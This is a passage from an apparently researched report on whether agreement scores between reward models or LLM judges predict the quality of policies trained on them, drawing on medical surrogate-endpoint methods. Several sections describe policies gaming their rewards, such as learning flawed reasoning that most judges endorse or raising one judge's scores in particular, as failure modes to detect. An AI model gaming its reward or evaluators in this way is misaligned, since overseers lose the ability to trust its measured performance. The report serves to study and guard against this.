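Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the reference labels looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. If 5% of labels were wrong and three judges each made independent errors on 3% of comparisons, their errors would appear to correlate at 0.59. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they did this for the ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Their data also came from RewardBench 2, which Kohli avoided because language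 models had supplied some of its labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human raters, but its data could not show how much of this came from disagreement among the raters.

Training experiments with checkable answers avoid this ambiguity. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models together judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the combined reward kept rising, because the policy had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the judges endorsed.

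A shared rubric can have the same effect as a shared bias, because comparing two judges that use the same rubric can't reveal what it leaves out. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a case in which a strong judge graded a policy's answers against a rubric. The judge did not become more likely to give undeserved credit, but judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the base policy's answers on 78% of prompts.

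### Using disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If one of two answers really is better and two reward models choose differently, at least one model is wrong. Similarly, by the triangle inequality, if two reward models are 0.4 apart, at least one is 0.2 or more from the true reward. Afrin and Shihab's two reference models had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, the models are 0.78 apart, so at least one is 0.39 or more from the true reward and correlates with it at about 0.7 at most.

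Researchers can find such conflicts by scoring the same answers with several models, without knowing the true reward or training a policy. The conflicts can also show where human review is most needed. Kohli's nine judges were right on 91% of the items where they were unanimous and 63% of the others. Independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong, so 91% would be a poor validation result, but the gap makes disagreement a useful sign that the judges may be wrong.

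Developers can also watch for growing disagreement while a policy trains. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If one judge always scored slightly higher, the gap between their scores would stay constant, so a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to raise the training judge's scores in particular.

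Disagreement between reward models can give false alarms and miss real errors. It doesn't show which model is wrong, and averaging may already have canceled the errors that cause it. Gleave and Irving found that having people label the comparisons on which an ensemble disagreed worked no better than having them label random ones. In the half-shared example, disagreement exposes only half of each model's errors. That fraction could fall further if a developer penalizes disagreement when training a policy, because training would remove answers on which the models disagree and keep those that every model overrates. A developer who wants to use disagreement as both a training penalty and a warning should therefore keep some reward models out of training.

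People can check for errors the models share by reviewing a sample of unanimous verdicts. In the three-model example, the half-shared and independent cases both had 86% agreement. If reviewers checked 100 unanimous verdicts, they would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one error in the half-shared case and about a 1.5% chance in the independent case. The sample could still miss rare errors, and reviewers who also mistake length for quality would approve the same long answers as the models.

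## Does a validated score stay valid for a new policy, optimizer or task?

Suppose a developer has trained policies on dozens of reward models and found that an agreement score predicted the results well. That evidence comes from one base policy, one optimization method and one set of prompts, but the developer will soon want to use the score with a newer policy. Doctors face the same problem when they want to judge one class of drugs using a surrogate endpoint validated on another.

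### Extending a surrogate to a new drug

The relationship between a surrogate and an outcome is *transportable* if it still holds in a setting where researchers have not measured the outcome. *Towards Optimal Use of Surrogate Markers to Improve Power* (2022) calls the assumption of transportability unavoidable.

The drug's effect on the surrogate can differ from earlier trials because the new trial measures it. For the surrogate to stay valid, its effect on the outcome and the drug's other effects on the outcome must either match the earlier trials or differ in ways that researchers can measure and correct for. Torcetrapib and fluoride probably didn't meet this condition because they harmed patients in ways that the surrogates didn't reflect.

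*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version of the assumption, that patients with the same baseline characteristics, such as age, respond alike in both populations and only the mix of patients differs. Under this assumption, researchers can reweight the earlier results to fit the new mix, as in the Los Angeles and New York example.

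The mix matters because it can reverse the average effect of even a single drug. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a good outcome becomes 40 percentage points more likely for patients whose surrogate improves because of the drug, and 60 points less likely for those whose surrogate gets worse. Nobody else is affected. These effects are the same in both trials:

| | Earlier trial | New trial |
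|---|---|---|
| Patients whose surrogate improves | 40% | 40% |
| Patients whose surrogate gets worse | 20% | 30% |
| Average effect on the surrogate | +20 points | +10 points |
| Average effect on the outcome | +4 points | −2 points |

The reversal can't happen if the drug never worsens anyone's surrogate, or if the harm to one group is no larger than the benefit to the other. With a new drug, researchers also have to assume that the effects within each group carry over from the old one.

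Changes in medical practice can alter the relationship between delayed cancer progression and survival too. *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport* (2026) compares three hypothetical cancer trials in which the drug delays progression equally. The drug's effect on survival differs across the trials because patients receive different treatments after progression. Similarly, adding or changing later stages of training could alter what an agreement score predicts.

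ISPOR warns against extending a surrogate to other treatments or patients, reflecting advice from NICE, Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee and the European HTA Coordination Group. Even the comparison group can matter, since a relationship may hold in trials against a placebo but not against another active drug.

If a new drug class has too few trials, statisticians can use a hierarchical model, which borrows some information from other classes without assuming that the classes are identical. This requires a fairly large number of trials from at least three classes. ISPOR also describes an analysis of the cancer drug nivolumab that relied on a surrogate relationship from interferon trials. ISPOR suggests asking experts how much the relationship might differ for nivolumab, then adjusting the prediction and its uncertainty accordingly.

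A simpler precaution is to compare the new setting with the old ones. *Comparing Biomarkers as Trial Level General Surrogates* (2015) would call the support for a surrogate "outside range" if, for example, a new trial enrolled only people in their twenties and the earlier trials had not covered that age group. For an agreement score, the characteristics to compare include the base policy, optimizer, optimization strength and prompts.

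### A new policy

Training favors outputs that score above the policy's average, so a reward model that gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write provides little training signal. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores with *reward variance*, the average squared distance between an output's reward and the policy's mean reward on that prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly drawn outputs.

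The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, even when its accuracy is perfect for both. Suppose it gives the cooking assistant's answers A, B and C scores of 1, 0.02 and 0, which is the correct order. The variance is 0.25 for a policy that writes A and C equally often, but about 0.0001 for a policy that almost never writes A and splits its answers between B and C.

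Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This minimum time applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. In the example, the variance is 2,500 times smaller for the second policy, so the minimum time is about 14 times longer if the constant is the same. Low variance slows training because it makes the gradient, which training uses to adjust the policy, very small, and the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

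Their next theorem shows that, for any base policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can make it fast. The accurate model is slow because it gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model gives a much higher score to a single good output and ranks the others wrongly. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, because only the pairs that include the good output are in the right order.

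A third theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose the buttermilk question has two good answers, milk with lemon juice and thinned yogurt. One reward model gives a high score only to the lemon answer, and another only to the yogurt answer. A policy that often writes the lemon answer but almost never the yogurt answer learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the yogurt answer but almost never the lemon answer. An agreement score that ignores the policy ranks the two reward models the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

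To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They built five reward models whose training pairs came partly from the policy's own outputs and partly from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order:

| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
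|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so the researchers first put all the reward models on a common scale.

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's outputs and −0.51 when it was measured on the dataset's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Because there were only six reward models, the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation is wide, from 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlations are partly due to including the compressed reward, and the researchers note that accuracy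 is not always negatively correlated with the results. The experiment shows that accuracy can mislead, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

It also shows that the source of the test outputs can matter. Wen and colleagues found accuracy on other models' outputs about as useful as accuracy on the policy's own. But the reward models in their main experiment differed only in how many training labels were wrong, so a model that was better on one kind of output was probably better on the other. Here the two accuracies moved in opposite directions. Reward models that did well on the dataset but poorly on the policy's outputs were bad for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

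Reward variance mainly predicts how fast a policy improves. In the first couple of passes, one learned reward model produced a better policy than ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM defined the true reward. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under learned reward models than under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. A score that predicts the results of a short run may therefore not predict those of a long one.

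Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies on four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65 to 91. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies, and it was not always the most accurate. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much.

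A developer can measure both variance and accuracy on a new policy's outputs without training it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, from the same research group, adjusts accuracy for how much each mistake is expected to harm training from a given base policy. The adjusted scores usually correlated better with the results for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

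### A new optimizer or new prompts

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses. This suggests that accuracy should predict best-of-n results better than PPO results, and *RewardBench 2* found that it does.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and used each to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They then evaluated the chosen answers on seven other tests.

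Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 results was 0.87. Treating these models as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91, much narrower than in the studies with ten or fewer reward models. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the 113 are variants of one another. All the answers came from a single language model.

For PPO, the researchers trained the same Tulu model on 17 reward models. They differed in whether they were built on Tulu models or on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and in whether their training data included the set of prompts used for PPO. The ranges below come from the full results:

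| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, matching prompts | 9 | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu, matching prompts, low scores | 3 | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu, other prompts | 2 | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | 3 | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so scores can't be compared across them. On the tests in the last column, the Tulu model scored 54.1 before PPO.

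Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three low-scoring models, which the researchers included as deliberately bad examples, it is −0.72. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but among the other 14, higher scores tended to go with worse policies. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the best results with best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO training on it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

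The reversal comes from the mismatched reward models. Among the nine well-matched ones, the results differ by only 1.2 points and have little relationship with the benchmark score. The researchers recommend building the reward model from the same lineage as the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but sharing that pretrained model was not enough to prevent the mismatch. The gap persisted with a weaker KL penalty, and scores from other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

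It isn't clear why lineage matters so much. Part of the explanation may be that reward models slightly favor answers from the language model they were built on. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with only three reward models built on Llama Instruct. Still, the result clearly shows that a score can be valid for one optimizer and misleading for another. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. That advice assumes the recipe will work as well when they start from a different language model.

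The optimizer can matter even if the reward is perfect. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the base policy gives the best answer at least one time in six. Best-of-16 sampling would find that answer at least about 95% of the time. REINFORCE, the simple algorithm PPO builds on, can make the best answer extremely rare while the average reward is still rising. Training then stalls, and recovery can take exponentially many steps.

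A KL penalty toward the base policy does not prevent this, but repeatedly resetting the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy helps. Two developers with the same base policy and the same perfect reward could therefore get very different results after the same amount of training.

### More optimization

Even with the same policy and optimizer, a score may stop predicting results when training goes further. In the classic study of this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators and tracked the true reward as policies moved away from the base policy. The true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined, as summarized in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

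Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clear law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one in a simplified model where each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence from the base policy, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

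The part with K limits how much a small change in the policy can gain, however much data is used. For best-of-sixteen sampling, K is about 1.84 if no two drafts tie, which limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations. Choosing by the true reward would gain 1.77, so the limit is fairly tight.

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

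Data therefore have sharply diminishing returns. If every response is relevant, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons, 5.2 with 300,000 and 6.2 with 150 million. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some datasets and policies come within a constant factor of the ceiling. They advise increasing K roughly in line with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

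This is one reason a score might not transfer to stronger optimization. At a KL divergence of 2, reward models trained on 600 and 300,000 comparisons both have a ceiling of 2 standard deviations, so the difference in data may hardly matter. At a KL divergence of 10, their ceilings are 3.8 and 4.5. A developer who validated a score only with weak optimization would probably miss this difference.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward reached, and log M without the square root explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which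 form was right. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better. Adding noise that changed about a third of the labels made the fit slightly worse.

The theorem assumes independent rewards, which excludes much of what makes reward models useful. A real reward model starts with knowledge from pretraining and can learn from comparisons of pancake recipes that clear quantities help in other recipes too. The formula represents this generalization only through p. Experiments with real reward models still fit the predicted shape, but they selected or reweighted existing responses from one base policy. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and policy training for later work.

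*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that if the proxy is wrong only on outputs that the base policy rarely writes, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, up to a certain time. But those outputs must be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. If one run requires them to be 1,000 times rarer than they would need to be at the start, a run twice as long requires them to be a million times rarer. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model that worked in a short run will work in a long one, as the food-poisoning example also shows.

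### More capable policies

A more capable policy may bring all of these changes at once, because it writes different outputs, developers may train it for longer, and people use it for harder tasks. A score validated with weaker policies and optimizers has not been tested on the outputs that stronger ones produce, so the new policy may be outside range, in the medical terms above. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper about reward systems that change during training, concludes from earlier research that developers must check rewards on the outputs a policy produces as it learns, not only on a fixed test set.

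Better policies can also make validation harder. *RewardBench 2* tried three stronger language models to generate answers for best-of-16 sampling. More of the 16 answers were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference, and results on different tests no longer correlated. The paper went back to the weaker Tulu model because it gave a more meaningful signal. That makes sense for comparing reward models, but the correlation of 0.87 therefore comes from a setting in which the policy still made many mistakes. Harder tests might restore the signal for stronger policies, but the score would then need validation on those tests.

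Reward models may improve along with policies, because developers build both from the same language models. *RewardBench 2* provides some evidence for this. Its reward models built on Llama Instruct and trained on the same data scored 72.8 with 8 billion parameters and 76.1 with 70 billion. Developers can also retrain a reward model on the new policy's outputs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, replacing all the dataset's pairs with pairs from the policy raised accuracy on the policy's outputs from 59% to 66% and doubled the reward variance.

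Developers who can write good criteria may not need a reward model as large as the best available. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies with three language models as judges, all applying the same written criteria. The policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge were about as good as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge or a leading commercial model. According to the paper, this is because a judge's reliability in applying the criteria matters more than its general ability.

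However, a reward model with a higher benchmark score can be worse for a particular policy. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 used for PPO, but all of them did worse than every well-matched Tulu model. Aouad and colleagues' result also suggests that collecting more comparisons is a slow way to support stronger optimization, because in their model doubling the achievable gain requires raising 2pM to roughly its fourth power.

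Even if reward models do keep pace, that would not show that the old agreement score still predicts which of them will produce the best policy. A retrained reward model may well be better than its predecessor, but the relationship between its score and the policy's behavior was estimated from earlier models.

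## What study would justify relying on an agreement score?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that fits the two-stage model of trial-level association to reward models. A developer who wants to rely on an agreement score needs more reward models than most experiments have used, a plan fixed in advance, and a test on kinds of reward model that were not used to fit the relationship.

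### The closest experiment so far

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a study in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They forecast how a policy will change if a developer swaps its reward model partway through training, by applying the rule for weak optimization to the change in scores. If longer answers tend to gain more from the swap than shorter ones, they predict that the policy's answers will get longer.

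To test it, the researchers made eight altered versions of one reward model, which rewarded headers, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources either more or less than the original did. A placebo version went through the same retraining with no change in what it rewarded. The researchers fixed all their forecasts before training six starting policies on each of the nine versions, for 54 runs. Two of the altered versions caused runaway answer length, so the researchers excluded them under a rule set beforehand. For the other six, the forecasts explained 82% of the change in headers, lists and length after 200 training steps. For three real replacement reward models, the forecasts explained 66% without refitting.

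A study of agreement scores could copy the experiment's placebo and fixed forecasts. But the forecasts mainly concern a policy's habits, and the altered versions all came from a single reward model, so the experiment can't show whether a score predicts how good a policy will be when different teams built the reward models.

### The decision and the outcome

The developer should first write down the decision that the score will inform. It should be specific enough to study, such as "choose one of about twenty reward models for PPO on this base policy." The goal "find out whether a reward model is good" is too vague.

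Netflix did something similar before it adopted a new proxy metric for its product tests. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), researchers picked 123 past tests that resembled the ones the metric would inform, then estimated how much the company would have gained by following each of several launch rules. The equivalent for an agreement score is the true reward a developer would have lost by always picking the reward model with the best score. This is more useful than a correlation because it gives more weight to mistakes that lose more true reward.

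The outcome should include specific harms as well as average quality, because one can improve while the other gets worse. But to be 95% confident that a policy produces a particular rare harm less than once in 10,000 outputs, someone has to check about 30,000 of its outputs and find no cases. Checking 45 policies this way would take about 1.35 million outputs.

Cheap automated judges can do much of the routine grading if researchers calibrate them on a few expensive grades and check them for each policy, as Landesberg and Narayan do. In their test with five policies, this method ordered 99% of policy pairs correctly with expensive grades for only 5% of the answers, at a fourteenth of the cost. The check flagged a deliberately unhelpful policy that the calibrated grades overrated. But grades that are right on average can still be wrong about rare outputs, so a study should look for serious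 harms separately, with prompts chosen to provoke them.

### Reward models, repeated runs and a control

The reward models should differ in underlying language model, preference data, size and training recipe, as the developer's real candidates do. Making them differ by reversing preference labels at random is easier but produces milder errors. Their quality should also span a realistic range, because a few terrible reward models can create a strong correlation that disappears among plausible candidates, as the PPO results in *RewardBench 2* showed.

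Luo and colleagues' robot experiments, which include repeated runs and a control trained on the true reward, are a good example of how to run the training. If the control also produces a bad policy, the optimizer is probably at fault rather than the learned reward model. The control also shows how much improvement was possible. When the true reward is human judgment, nobody can train on it directly, so a trusted model has to substitute for it, and people should evaluate at least some of the final policies.

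Repeated runs matter because random variation in training lowers the measured correlation. Suppose the standard deviation of policy quality between runs on the same reward model is half that between reward models. A true correlation of 0.95 would then appear as about 0.85 with one run per reward model and about 0.91 with three.

### Fixing the score in advance

Researchers should register one main score and the coverage distribution before training starts, and label everything else as exploratory. This keeps them from picking the best of many scores afterward.

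They could register a combination of scores. Economists do this with the *surrogate index*, which Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang introduced in 2019. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes it as a weighted combination of short-term outcomes that recovers the average long-term effect of a treatment under a surrogacy assumption. That assumption is demanding, because the short-term outcomes must together capture all of the treatment's long-term effects. In practice, economists fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones and use the prediction as the surrogate.

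For reward models, the combination might include accuracy and reward variance. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) further supports including variance. An 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed test set, but during training it gave nearly the same reward to every answer in a group. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards and produced the best policy in the comparison. However, with only about fifteen reward models, researchers can't reliably estimate more than one or two weights.

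The best score also depends on how much data the developer will have. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied 307 product tests from an online recommendation system. They judge a proxy by how well its measured effect tracks the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = correlation of the true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

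A large test has little noise, so the best proxy is the one whose true effects are most closely related to the outcome. In a small test, a less relevant proxy may work better if it is easier to measure precisely. Similarly, accuracy on dangerous prompts might predict harm best if a developer has thousands of labeled examples, but be too noisy to use with fifty.

Dandapanthula and colleagues show that the base policy's own outputs can be a poor coverage distribution. Suppose there are 100 distinct bad outputs that the reward model overrates, and each makes up one in 10,000 of the base policy's outputs. Labeling 7,000 outputs would miss about half of the bad ones. The researchers propose *envelope sampling*, which draws each output in proportion to the highest probability it could reach under any plausible corrected reward. In their simplified model, about 1,500 labels chosen this way would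 cover all 100 bad outputs with 95% probability.

Because envelope sampling starts from a policy already optimized on the reward model, mixing the base policy's outputs with those each candidate ranks highest in best-of-n sampling might approximate it with less compute. Every candidate should then be scored on the same mixture, so that differences in their scores don't come from differences in the test.

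### Fitting and testing the relationship

The two-stage model needs one addition, because reward models from the same family tend to share flaws:

true gain = λ₀ + λ₁ × score + family effect + remainder

measured gain = true gain + run-to-run error

The gain is the policy's improvement over the base policy. Fitting both equations together corrects for random variation in training, but the agreement score still has to be computed with different prompts and graders from those used to evaluate the policy.

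Cross-validation should leave out a whole family of reward models at a time. Leaving out one Llama-based model but keeping four others is an easier test than the one a developer faces when a new family appears. The researchers should also fit the relationship with one optimizer and use it to predict the results of another. If that prediction fails, the score may still be useful, but only with the first optimizer. *PROXIMA* looks for segments of users in which a proxy fails, and the researchers could do the same with types of prompt.

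### How many reward models?

Suppose a developer adopts the standard usually attributed to IQWiG, under which the lower end of the correlation's 95% interval must be at least 0.85. The required number of reward models follows from Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Fisher's z-transformation stretches the correlation scale near 1, so that z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the correlation, where n is the number of independent reward models. A correlation of 0.85 becomes 1.256 and one of 0.95 becomes 1.832, a gap of 0.576. If the observed correlation is 0.95, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85 when 1.96/√(n − 3) is no larger than this gap. This requires n − 3 to be at least 11.6, so the study needs 15 reward models. If the observed correlation is 0.90, z is 1.472 and the gap is only 0.216, so n − 3 must be at least 82.3 and the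 study needs 86 reward models.

These numbers assume that the study happens to observe exactly that correlation. If the true correlation is 0.95, a study with 15 reward models has only about an even chance of observing 0.95 or more. For an 80% chance of success, replace 1.96 with 2.80. The table allows three training runs per reward model and three for the control:

| Correlation | Reward models if observed | Training runs | Reward models for an 80% chance if true | Training runs |
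|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15 | 48 | 27 | 84 |
| 0.92 | 38 | 117 | 74 | 225 |
| 0.90 | 86 | 261 | 172 | 519 |

At the 1,500 processor-hours per PPO run mentioned earlier, the smallest study would take 72,000 processor-hours and the largest about 780,000. At $2 per processor-hour, that is between $144,000 and $1.6 million, which is less than the SABRE project spent on bone density. Wang and colleagues' 54 runs used a smaller policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, and took about 770 processor-hours in total, so 519 such runs would take about 7,400. But to rely on runs this small, the developer would have to assume that the relationship also holds for larger policies.

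The study needs more reward models if some come from the same family. If they come in families of three and the correlation within a family is 0.5, 30 reward models provide only as much information as 15 independent ones. Testing a second optimizer that also requires training doubles the number of runs.

### From a correlation to a cut-off

For a reward distance, the surrogate threshold effect is the largest distance at which the developer can still predict with confidence that the trained policy will be better than the base policy.

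Suppose the study finds that

predicted gain = 10 − 25 × distance

and that actual gains differ from the prediction with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the line were known exactly, the 95% interval would extend 3.9 points either way. The predicted gain would therefore have to be above 3.9, which requires a distance below 0.24. With 15 reward models spread evenly between distances of 0.1 and 0.5, uncertainty about the line lowers the threshold to 0.22. With six reward models it falls to 0.14. (These figures treat the reward models as independent.)

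The correlation between distance and gain in this example is about −0.84. The score would fail the IQWiG standard, but it could still identify reward models that are very likely to improve the policy.

The distance would be much less useful for choosing between two reward models. Comparing two policies involves two prediction errors, so the standard deviation of the difference is 2.8 points. The predicted gains therefore have to differ by at least 5.5 points, which requires the distances to differ by at least 0.22. Two reward models within the first threshold would rarely differ by that much, so the developer would know that both are probably better than nothing but not which is better.

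Each specific harm needs its own threshold. A reward model should have to meet all of them, because a distance that guarantees a better average answer may be too large to rule out an increase in dangerous answers.

### How much evidence each use needs

| Use of the score | What a mistake costs | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding bad candidates | A good reward model is lost | The score separates bad from good models in held-out families, and the developer trains on a few rejected ones to check |
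| Ranking good candidates | The policy is somewhat worse than it could have been | The relationship holds among good models alone, with the same optimizer and a similar base policy |
| Replacing evaluation of the trained policy | Harm reaches users unnoticed | Accurate predictions for new families, optimizers and strengths of optimization, including predictions of rare harms |

A fairly weak relationship can justify the first use. Companies accept weak proxies when they make many small decisions. Individual product tests are so noisy that Tripuraneni and colleagues' best combination of metrics had a quality of only 0.30 in held-out tests, compared with 0.28 for an older method.

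A score that correlates highly with policy quality can still often put two reward models in the wrong order. The same paper gives a formula for the chance that a proxy and an outcome move in the same direction. For two randomly chosen reward models, the chance that the score orders them correctly is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between score and policy quality. This is 82% for a correlation of 0.85 and 90% for 0.95. Developers usually care about pairs that are closer than random ones, so the error rate would be higher.

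For ranking, the developer can also combine the score with results from training runs. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a way for companies to combine a proxy with the real outcome, giving the proxy more weight if effects on the two have moved together in past experiments. In the example above, the score predicts a policy's gain with an error of 2 points. If one training run measures the gain with an error of 1 point, the best estimate gives the run 80% of the weight, and the combined error is 0.89 points. The score adds little once the run exists, so it is mainly useful for deciding which policies to train.

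No feasible study is likely to justify the third use. Such a study would have to cover harms that appear only with new policies or stronger optimization, and evaluating a finished policy usually takes few resources compared with training it.

### Would something else work better?

For a single important choice, developers should skip the score and evaluate trained policies. Validating a score is worthwhile only if they will use it for many choices. If the score lets a developer train policies on five candidates instead of twenty, it saves 15 runs per choice. A 48-run study would then save more runs than it took after four choices. A 519-run study would need 35, and the base policy may well change before then.

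Developers could share the burden of such a study by pooling their data, as drug companies did when they gave SABRE their trial data. ISPOR calls for an open repository of surrogate validation studies, and says there is an ethical imperative to make patient data from all randomized trials available for further analysis. A similar repository for reward models would record each model's scores, the training setup and the resulting policy's behavior. It would have to include failed runs, because leaving them out would make agreement scores look more predictive than they are.

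A more serious objection is that a short training run, or one with a smaller policy, would be a better surrogate than any agreement score. It measures behavior after some optimization, and in other fields early results often predict later ones well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions from 14 days of data with actual results after 63 days for 1,098 variants in 200 Netflix tests. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That is less impressive given that always guessing "no significant effect" would have been right for about 79% of the 63-day results.

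The launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes that the early data supported, 79% also passed the 63-day test, and these made up 65% of all the changes that passed. None of the changes that the early data supported was significantly harmful. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed improvements, and the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many tests.

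*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that people in the industry expect early versions of an outcome to work poorly when the outcome is infrequent or the product changes radically. Rare harms and new kinds of reward model are similar cases. Short training runs were misleading in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who ranked six altered reward models by how much each widened the gap between the proxy reward and the reward from two stronger models. The ranking after about 25 steps had a correlation of −0.77 with the ranking after 200, so a developer who stopped early would have ranked the models in nearly the reverse order. The three real replacements in the experiment kept the same order, so the reversal may be uncommon in practice.

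Researchers can use the same study to test whether a policy's early result predicts its final one better than the agreement score does, and whether using both is better still. They can save the policy at step 30 of each full training run and evaluate it, which takes little extra compute because the run passes through that step anyway.

The last objection is that some outcomes are too dangerous to cause deliberately, even for a study. Researchers can use milder stand-ins in a sealed environment, such as a simulated robot that opens the wrong drawer or an agent that deletes a worthless file. But the study then validates the score only for the stand-in, and researchers have to assume that the result carries over to the real danger. A bad score could still be a good reason to reject a reward model where such dangers exist, but approving one would take more than a good score.
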